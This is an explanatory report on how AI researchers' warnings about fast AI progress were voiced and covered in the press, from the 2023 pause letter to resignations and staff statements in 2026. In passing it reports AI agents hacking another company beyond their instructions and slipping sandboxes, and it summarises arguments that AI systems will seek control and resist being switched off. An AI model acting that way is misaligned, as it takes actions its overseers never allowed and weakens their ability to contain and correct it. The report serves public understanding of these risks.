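# AI researchers' alarm about rapid progress: how it is reported and what it is worth as evidence

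## What counts as researchers raising the alarm, and who has done it?

Since early 2023, many people who research and build artificial intelligence have said in public that the technology is improving fast enough to frighten them. They include the heads of some of the companies that sell AI, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning. Deep learning is the method behind today's AI, and it involves training large artificial neural networks on data. In this report, a warning is any public expression of alarm about AI by someone who researches or builds it. That includes researchers' open letters and survey answers, but not the signatures of actors, several of whom signed one of the best-known letters.

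Most of the recent warnings are about large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code. These models increasingly work as "agents" that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are called frontier AI companies.

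In these warnings, superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Hinton explained why he finds alignment hard in a May 2023 talk, reported in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. His argument, which does not assume malice, is that a system able to set its own subgoals will soon find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", because control helps with almost any other goal.

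Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, in a repeating cycle. If each round speeds up the next, the result could be what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Leo Gao of OpenAI likened it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes a white paper in which Hinton and others, including OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the mechanism. They estimated that once models reach expert level at AI research, a single developer could run a workforce of them equal to millions of top human researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year's advances arrive in weeks. They also thought all this far from certain, because computing power might run short, training runs take time, and extra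 ability might bring diminishing returns.

### Four claims in one sentence

A warning often mixes claims about what AI can do now, how fast it is improving, how dangerous that is, and what people should do. One sentence in the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) makes all four. It says that "this level of planning and management is not happening", which is a claim about what people should be doing. It also says companies are racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds". "Ever more powerful" is about speed, and "digital minds" is a rather loaded description of what the systems already are. The danger it describes is that nobody, including the makers, can "understand, predict, or reliably control" them.

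Any of these claims can be true without the others. AI could be improving quickly and still be harmless, and a mediocre system could do a lot of damage if used carelessly. People who agree about the danger can also disagree about policy. Bengio signed the letter asking for a pause, whereas Hinton, just as worried, said a few weeks later that stopping might be rational but was naive to expect.

Some warnings address only AI's abilities and rate of progress, or only its dangers. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI had gone from struggling to produce one coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. A reader could accept this claim about ability and speed without feeling any alarm. The 2023 statement on extinction risk is a single sentence about danger and priorities. It doesn't mention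 what any existing system can do, so someone who found the chatbots of 2023 unimpressive could have sincerely signed it.

The two claims about capability concern what AI systems can do now and how fast they are improving. Measurements provide direct evidence about both, and the sections below mostly test these two claims. Showing that such systems are dangerous takes a further argument about what they would do and what could stop them, and a policy also depends on values.

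### The forms a warning takes

A joint statement is good evidence that many people accept a text, but it reveals little about their reasons. The organisers of the extinction statement deliberately kept it to one sentence. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct text might help. It probably did, but a shorter text also makes each signature less informative. The pause letter's page lists 31,810 signatures, but this is not a count of researchers, because the page also invites visitors to sign.

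A researcher who resigns gives up a job, which makes the resignation harder to dismiss as talk, but what it is evidence of depends on the claim. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus (2026) was roughly right that Coxon's three years inside OpenAI and Anthropic qualified him to testify to what people there believe, but did not make him an authority on how a machine would kill everyone.

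A serving leader who writes a signed essay has room to give reasons and has seen results that the public has not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "AI has been advancing drastically fast" since roughly that summer, and he is presumably in a position to know. But he also runs a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared, as Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and readers can't tell from an essay how far its author's interests shaped it.

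People can tell a reporter things anonymously that they wouldn't say under their own names. But readers then can't tell whether the speaker trains models or just works at the same company as people who do, or whether the speaker's view is common there. Anonymity isn't proof of bad faith, though. Six of the thirteen signers of the 2024 letter on the right to warn withheld their names, and according to the letter, some of them feared retaliation.

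Surveys are the only form of alarm here that also collects the views of people who aren't worried. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Survey results can be skewed by how the questions are worded and by who chooses to reply.

A researcher's public change of mind is informative because people dislike giving up a position they have held for years, so something must have prompted it. But it can't show that the researcher had a good reason.

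### From the pause letter to the wave of 2026

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the pause letter. It asks AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months.
- Spring 2023: Hinton leaves Google and begins to speak about the dangers of AI. Bengio signs the pause letter and turns from pure research towards advocacy.
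- 30 May 2023: Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meta's leaders do not sign, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes.
- 4 June 2024: Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask companies to let staff criticise them over risk without reprisal. Eleven of the thirteen signers are current or former OpenAI employees. They write that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do.
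- 22 October 2025: the Future of Life Institute releases a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The signers that Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists run from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.
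- July 2026: 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support work on ways of slowing automated AI development.
- September 2026: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for an industry slowdown. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that on the same day OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday. Coxon resigns. Amodei publishes his essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk respond favourably. The white paper on the intelligence explosion follows on 28 September.
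- November 2026: Axios reports, from unnamed staff, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their strongest models can be released safely. Around the end of the month Amodei publishes a second essay, with principles for legislation that Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes through one by one.

The heads of the companies made different claims at the start and end of this list. In May 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement about danger. By September 2026 Amodei was describing a speed-up that he dated to a particular summer, which is a claim about capability that could prove false.

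### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

In a 2021 graduation address in Mumbai, Hinton said that robots taking over was "a very long way off" and that autonomous weapons frightened him much more. Two years later he told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but obviously no longer did. CNN reported both remarks in May 2023. "I have suddenly switched my views," he told *MIT Technology Review*, in an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted. He had worked part-time at Google for a decade, and said he left so that he could talk freely, not to criticise the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He also gave his age, 75, as part of the reason.

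He argued that models such as GPT-4 were starting to do commonsense reasoning, and he estimated that they knew a thousand times as much as a person despite having far fewer connections than a brain. He also argued that identical copies of a digital model can run on many machines and immediately share whatever one of them learns, whereas people have to teach each other slowly. But this second point was just as true in 2021, when he was not worried. It is unclear from his published remarks whether the performance of the new models mainly changed his mind or he came late to an argument that had been available all along.

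Bengio has described his change of mind in more detail. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on controlling superhuman AI and followed the argument, but carried on as before because human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away". When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected to be, and GPT-4 then showed progress at deliberate reasoning, which he had thought was missing. He seems to have been most unsettled that the basic design had probably not changed, only the amount of computing power and data. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. He also concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

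Hinton's and Bengio's warnings amount to rather less than two separate pieces of evidence. Both men were reacting to the same few models in the same few months, and Bengio's account borrows a point about copying that Hinton made in a talk in May. But Bengio wasn't simply following Hinton, because he had signed the pause letter before that talk.

Bengio's view has since changed again. Goldman (2026) reported that in January 2026 he said his new research had shifted his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin" towards optimism. This change concerned the danger of AI rather than its rate of progress. Three months earlier, in support of the superintelligence statement, he had said that AI could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks within a few years.

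### Who does not share the alarm

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees with his fellow laureates about nearly all of it. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone telling them to. LeCun blamed bad engineering. He said the agents did what people had asked of them, and the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks talk of extinction is itself harmful, and called it "extremely destructive" in an interview for Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

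LeCun also disagrees about capability. Brown University (2026) reported a talk in which he called language models essentially a dead end on the way to human-level AI. He thinks human-level AI requires "world models", systems that predict the consequences of an action and use those predictions to plan. In Seoul in October he said that AI outside mathematics and software only reproduces knowledge that people have already gathered. He added that progress comes gradually, field by field, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, and he opposed a slowdown, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 160 years old, found with the company's Claude model. According to Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*,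 LeCun replied that current systems still can't do physical and practical things that a child picks up naturally.

That reply is consistent with what he had said in Seoul, since he had already exempted mathematics. But the exemption matters, because AI research is largely mathematics and software, so recursive self-improvement might get a long way without the physical skills he finds lacking. LeCun also has a stake in the outcome, because his new company, AMI Labs, is betting on a different kind of AI. If Amodei's testimony is discounted for his business interests, LeCun's should be too.

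Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer at Berkeley, objects to the vocabulary, and called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026). He found no credible step in Hinton's argument about copying, and he too blamed the Hugging Face incident on bad engineering practices. Marcus is closer to the alarmed researchers than either of them. He accepts that people at the companies believe what they say, and he expects superintelligence to arrive eventually. But he complains that he has never seen any of them carefully explain how it would lead to every human's death.

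## Why do some researchers speak out while others stay silent?

LeCun, Jordan and Marcus argue their case in public, and so do the people they disagree with. Most AI researchers say nothing in public either way. They may not be worried, they may have too much to lose by speaking, or each may be waiting for somebody else to go first.

### What speaking costs

Frontier AI companies pay researchers partly in equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes the employee's own, over time. Until 2024 OpenAI used this equity to keep people quiet after they left. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company's exit papers contained a lifelong promise not to criticise it and forbade people to mention the promise. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity that had already vested. Because the promise was secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were silent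 because they had no criticisms or because they had signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would handle human-level AI responsibly. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement for departing staff, which by his account put about $1.7 million of equity at risk, most of what his family owned. After Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former staff from them and said it would not take back vested equity. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to do so and was embarrassed by it. Kokotajlo then helped write the June 2024 letter on the right to warn. His case became public because he was willing to lose the money, and nobody outside the company knows how many of his colleagues had similar worries and signed.

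Coxon gave up unvested equity when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had worked there for four months on pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs vast quantities of data. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that staff must stay for six months before any of their stock vests. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he retains some financial interest in how people see the industry. Mills also noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had done so after years of work, presumably with their stock already vested. If so, vesting schedules partly determine when the public hears a warning, because a worried employee who is due a large grant has a good reason to stay quiet until it vests.

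Career concerns also affect who speaks out. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a researcher who publicly accuses one of them may not be hired by the others. Coxon avoided this problem by leaving the industry.

Embarrassment also discourages researchers from speaking out. Newton (2026) wrote in *The AI safety vibe shift* that until that week, existential risk had been "a fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists". A researcher who brought it up risked sounding like a crank. Embarrassment often leads people to tone down a warning rather than stay silent. Coxon wrote in a post, reproduced in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private.

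### The replies to Coxon

Coxon, whose complaint became famous for the phrase "gambling with our lives", thought the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was inadequate to the pressure it was under, because researchers who can see the hazards carry on in the belief that a competitor would otherwise get there first. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out that he did not call either company's safety work fake. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported his view that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas those at Anthropic understand the stakes and race anyway. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but he was afraid that it would have to.

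Two people who still worked there publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This was his personal estimate, though not every news report presented it as one. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He rated the risk from current models as low, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), so his fear was about systems that nobody has built yet.

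Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, posted a longer thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He wrote that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. He also wrote that existing methods can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but can't robustly align them. He stays because he hopes his own research makes the worst outcomes less likely.

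Marks and Coxon partly disagree about what developers believe. Marks wrote about AI developers in general, but Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed the stakes. Marks may have been generalising from Anthropic. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman of CNN say that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over its safety protocols, and a company that began that way presumably attracts people who already worry.

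Anthropic employees could also sound alarmed that week at fairly little risk. Amodei soon said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo, 2026). By 12 September both he and Altman had called for AI development to slow down (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). Hubinger and Marks could hardly have known how their chief executive would respond when they posted, but they knew he had signed the July statement on pacing AI development. Hubinger probably took a greater risk by saying that the company had no plan than by saying that AI might kill everyone, because Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares.

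### The smoke-filled room

Money and careers can't fully explain the silence, because people with little to lose also stay quiet and the worry was apparently well known inside the companies. *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026), Egypt Independent's summary of a New York Times investigation, describes an internal chat in which one Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had only made public what all of them had been saying. About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google told the Times about encrypted chats and private dinners where staff organised efforts to raise awareness of the risks.

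Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, offered an explanation for this kind of reticence in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The essay relies on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They invited students to an interview and left them in a waiting room with a questionnaire. After a few minutes they began pumping smoke through a wall vent and watched through one-way glass to see whether anyone would report it. They ended the trial if nobody did so within six minutes of noticing the smoke.

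Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Other students sat with two actors who had been told to glance at the smoke and carry on writing, and only one in ten of those students reported it. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants, and in five of them nobody reported the smoke. If each person in a group had been as likely to report it as a student sitting alone, at least one person would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), but someone did in only 38%.

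Yudkowsky explained the silence as pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others are reacting, and everyone takes everyone else's composure as a sign that nothing is wrong. He argued that a fire alarm ends this, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Everybody hears the alarm and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out. He thought that no future result would work as an alarm for AGI by making fear socially acceptable all at once, and that people waiting for one would still be waiting when it was too late. He therefore argued that they should act on the evidence they already had.

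The experiment was small, and its setting was very different from an AI company. Ten people sat with the actors, and the participants spent only minutes together, whereas AI researchers argue with one another for years. Judging by the group chat, Anthropic's staff in 2026 seem to have known each other's views. Pluralistic ignorance fits better with researchers elsewhere, who could see only what the companies' staff were willing to say in public.

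In her long reply *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace, who runs the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, accepted for the sake of argument that fear of looking frightened makes people less cautious. But she disputed that alarms reliably solve this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat with actors stayed where they were even though a fire alarm was ringing. People also ignore alarms in airports, hospitals and their own kitchens. Grace doubted that people escape danger by waiting for an alarm. More often, she thought, evidence accumulates, the conversation escalates, and a few people call the problem early and put up with the embarrassment. An alarm may help mainly by giving people an excuse to act, as a friend might by saying "I'm calling it – this is smoke", even if that friend isn't especially reliable.

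If Yudkowsky is right that the social signals stay useless until the end, a person has to choose between acting now and never acting in time. Grace thinks the signals are slow and biased towards nonchalance but do respond to evidence, in which case it makes sense to correct for the bias and make it easier for the next person to speak.

Events since 2023 look more like what Grace described. Concern grew gradually, through letters, resignations and changes of mind, and Coxon acted as the friend who speaks up. After his posts, a safety researcher at OpenAI called for companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote of his own fear that AI could wipe out humanity. But Yudkowsky was partly right, because the summer's break-ins by AI agents were about as clear an alarm as anyone could expect, and they did not settle the matter. LeCun and Jordan saw them as bad engineering. The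 security experts Hall (2026) consulted for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* thought the incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic. One could also agree with Grace that such alarms are rare and conclude that somebody ought to build one.

### How a joint statement creates common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without common knowledge, a hundred researchers may all want AI development to slow down while each believes that the other ninety-nine would think less of anyone who said so.

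John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, explained why he signed the July 2026 statement in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Each company says that it can't slow down alone, so its staff have little reason to press for a slowdown unless they expect rivals to do the same. A public list with names from all the main companies gives them some grounds to expect it.

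In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that shows how much can depend on who goes first. In one example, each of a hundred people will speak once a certain number of others have spoken, and these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks, which prompts the person with threshold 1, and so on until all hundred have spoken. But if the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would speak and nobody would follow. Opinions in the two groups are almost the same, but an observer would think everyone in the first group was worried and only one eccentric in the second. So the number of people who speak is a poor guide to the number who agree. A joint statement avoids this problem because all the names appear together, so nobody has to be the second to speak.

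This may help explain why Coxon got a response that people who left earlier didn't. Fortune (2026) counted his resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier companies since 2023, and named public support from current staff as one of the main differences. He resigned about six weeks after the July statement, which Marks had signed and linked to in his thread. The list of signers seems likely to have made it easier to agree publicly with Coxon, though the reckless behavior of AI agents that summer probably helped too.

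However, a statement creates common knowledge only of its own text. The July signers wanted ways of slowing AI down, but a person could want those without expecting to use them. Marks described the statement as coming from staff who "desperately want to slow down". Some signers surely do, but we can't tell from the signatures how many.

### Experts who have not met the argument

Some researchers may stay silent because the question has never had much to do with their work. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and roughly a tenth were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly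 disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Average agreement in Field's survey | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
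| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that humans can simply switch off a misbehaving system. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought that researchers should worry. Field calls these worldviews "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". They are clusters of correlated beliefs, and many respondents must fall somewhere between them. About 78% of the whole sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can be exaggerated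 and still deserve attention.

The safety researchers also knew different things from the other experts. Hinton's argument that AI systems with almost any goal will seek control rests on an idea called instrumental convergence. In Field's detailed results, 21% of the experts knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field understates their knowledge in the abstract, writing that only 21% had heard of it. The safety researchers, in turn, were somewhat less familiar than the others with standard machine learning ideas such as Markov random fields.

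Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. A dozen or so safety researchers, who know the term from their work, could produce a good part of that correlation. Causation might also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are the most likely to read about it. Field came closer to testing the idea by giving each participant one of four short passages at random, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and no passage had a clearly larger effect than the others. Five minutes of reading is a weak intervention, but the result gives little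 support to the view that sceptics only need to hear the argument.

The survey supports the more modest claim that many competent AI researchers had never had much reason to form a view about catastrophe, and that their silence before 2026 was probably neither fear nor considered dissent.

### Doubt and distance from the work

Marks's claim about seniority can be compared with an older finding about who trusts a technology. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people judged the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the measurements had doubts, because they knew how much judgement had gone into them. Officials and managers who were committed to the missile programme but relied on other people's results were the most confident. Doubt was greatest among people far from the programme, who either distrusted the institutions behind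 it or backed a rival technology such as the bomber. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough", because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

LeCun fits the far end of this curve closely, since his company is betting on a rival technology. Whether Marks's claim fits depends on what people are certain about. Senior managers, who see results as charts and summaries, should be surer that AI will soon become superhuman than the researchers who spend their days watching models fail. Someone who is sure of this has more to fear, so concern should rise with seniority, as Marks wrote. But by MacKenzie's pattern, senior people should also be the most confident that the company can keep its systems under control, which should make them the least concerned. If Marks is right, either the trough doesn't hold for beliefs about control or some stronger influence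 hides it.

The version that fits implies that leaders are more frightened partly because they are further from the details, which is unflattering to them. Senior staff may instead see more unreleased results. Or they may have joined early, when few people went to work on advanced AI unless they already thought it was very important, in which case seniority only reflects the beliefs they arrived with. Seniority is also a doubtful measure of distance from the details in a company where team leaders such as Hubinger still direct research.

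The trough doesn't always hold, either. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who did fieldwork among climate modellers, argued in 2005 that the people who build a model can be less critical of it than scientists who work close by, because the builders have invested so much in it. Marks's claim is one sentence in a social media thread, with no supporting numbers. Coxon's remark about executives who express fear in private is consistent with that claim, but he had worked at the same company, and Marks was replying to him.

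### Who is missing

Researchers can speak out most easily once they have been paid or have a reputation. Hinton was 75 when he left Google. A junior researcher with no vested stock, or with a visa that depends on the job, has much more to lose by saying the same thing. This and the private dinners suggest that there is more alarm inside the companies than the public hears.

But unworried employees are missing from the public record too, and they have even less reason to speak. People rarely resign to announce that things are going fine, and reporters rarely seek them out to hear it. At a company whose chief executive, alignment lead and founding story all treat extinction as a real possibility, employees may find it more awkward to call the danger overblown than to express alarm. The smoke experiment would then run in reverse, with each person taking the others' alarm as evidence of danger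 and not mentioning that they see none themselves. Marks's "AI developers believe" could be a sincere description of such a company and still be wrong about a fair number of its employees.

Researchers who worry about other harms get less attention. Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. She says Google fired her, but Google said she resigned. She suffered for speaking at least as plainly as Coxon did, about problems that already existed, and no chief executive said that he mostly agreed with her.

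Counting the people who speak out doesn't show how many researchers are alarmed, because alarmed and unalarmed employees both have reasons to keep quiet, and nobody outside the companies knows which reasons are stronger. The companies could find out by polling their researchers anonymously. A poll of every researcher at Anthropic, broken down by seniority and by how much hands-on work each person does, would quickly test both Marks's claim and MacKenzie's.

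## What happens to a warning between the researcher and the headline?

Without such a poll, outsiders learn what AI researchers think mostly from the news, and often from a headline alone. A reporter has to shorten what a researcher wrote, and an editor then has to shorten it again. Most of the signed warnings of 2026 are public in full, so anyone can compare them with the coverage to see which words were left out.

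### Asking for brakes

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement from July 2026, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Before any slowdown could happen, Washington would have to back the effort, other countries would have to join it, engineers would have to build the tools, and somebody would have to decide to use them. The signers wrote only that society "may need the option to buy time", and they were referring to automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research, not to AI in general.

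CNN sent a story about the statement to its subscribers on 29 July, and the Los Angeles television station ABC7 ran it online as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In the first sentence, top staffers "urged the US government to slow the pace of artificial intelligence development". That sentence leaves out the tools, the international effort and the word "automated", and it turns a request for the means to slow development into a request that Washington slow it. The second paragraph quotes the actual request and a later one quotes the line about buying time, so the reporter had clearly read the statement, but many readers stop before the second paragraph.

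Other reporters were brief without making this mistake. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote for Fortune that the signers wanted help building tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary" and were not asking any company to slow down yet. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, told readers of The Next Web that the letter "is not a call to stop". The headline on Stan's page, "1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down", is livelier than the browser title but still accurate because it includes the words "a way to". Notebookcheck's similar headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, leaves out those three words and is wrong, even though the article includes the phrase "if necessary".

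In CNN's defence, some signers may really want a slowdown. A copy of *Pacing the Frontier*'s signatory list made on 28 July includes 70 personal comments, which conflict. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI without proper care "could do more harm than good", but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* is one of the few stories that mention this disagreement. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". That fits Hadfield's comment, but Clyde sounds ready for something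 close to a pause. CNN's sentence and Wildeford's each describe some of the signers, but all of them agreed only to the wording of the statement.

It is also unclear who was speaking. Most reporters presented the statement as the work of employees, and individuals did sign it. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) includes Altman's remark that OpenAI had helped shape the language, and Stan noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. giga.law's headline, *OpenAI, Anthropic Ask U.S. Government to 'Deliberately Pace' AI Development*, names the employers instead of the employees. This is strictly a mistake, but it conveys something true that "employees urge" leaves out, which is that staff at those two companies were probably not defying their bosses by signing.

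By 10 August, less than two weeks after publication, the statement had reached the US Senate. In a letter to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote that "the top scientists at the companies you lead" had called for "a pause button". That is a reasonable metaphor for tools that somebody might use one day, but Sanders cited the statement, which asked for work on such tools, to support a demand to "Pause AI development" straight away. Hadfield and Sawyer would presumably have opposed an immediate pause.

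### How employees became researchers

In September, The News International's *Why AI's own builders are suddenly begging you to slow down* (2026) reported that "roughly 1,400 researchers" had signed the statement. In the best-known version, the signers are 1,171 employees. The number and the description changed for different reasons.

The number of signatures changed because people kept signing. The list of 28 July had 1,134, of which 267 were anonymous. Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gave 1,273, and on 2 August the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) gave 1,324 in *Open letters about AI development*. A total of about 1,400 by September is quite believable. The figures 1,134, 1,171 and 1,324 were each probably right on their day, so the differences between them aren't good evidence of careless reporting.

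Changing "employees" to "researchers" is an error. The list includes eminent researchers, among them the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but also recruiters, account executives, an OpenAI lawyer, a network engineer and a content producer. It does not show how many signers do research, because hundreds gave no job title and many others are "Member of Technical Staff", a title that these companies give to both researchers and engineers. The relabelling began on the first day. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) has "AI researchers" in the headline and "a group of tech workers" in the first sentence.

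The list of signers doesn't amount to 1,400 expert judgements, though someone who reads that 1,400 researchers signed will naturally take it that way. A recruiter at Anthropic may be right about AI, and may learn a good deal from colleagues, but isn't an expert on it. The list isn't a cross-section of the industry either, since 533 of the first 1,134 signers worked at Anthropic and only 62 at Meta, a far larger company.

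### Ten years or three

In his post of 9 September 2026, which TechSpot reproduced, Hubinger put the chance of extinction at ">10% within the next decade". Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036, while Coxon's is the 2020s, which had little more than three years left.

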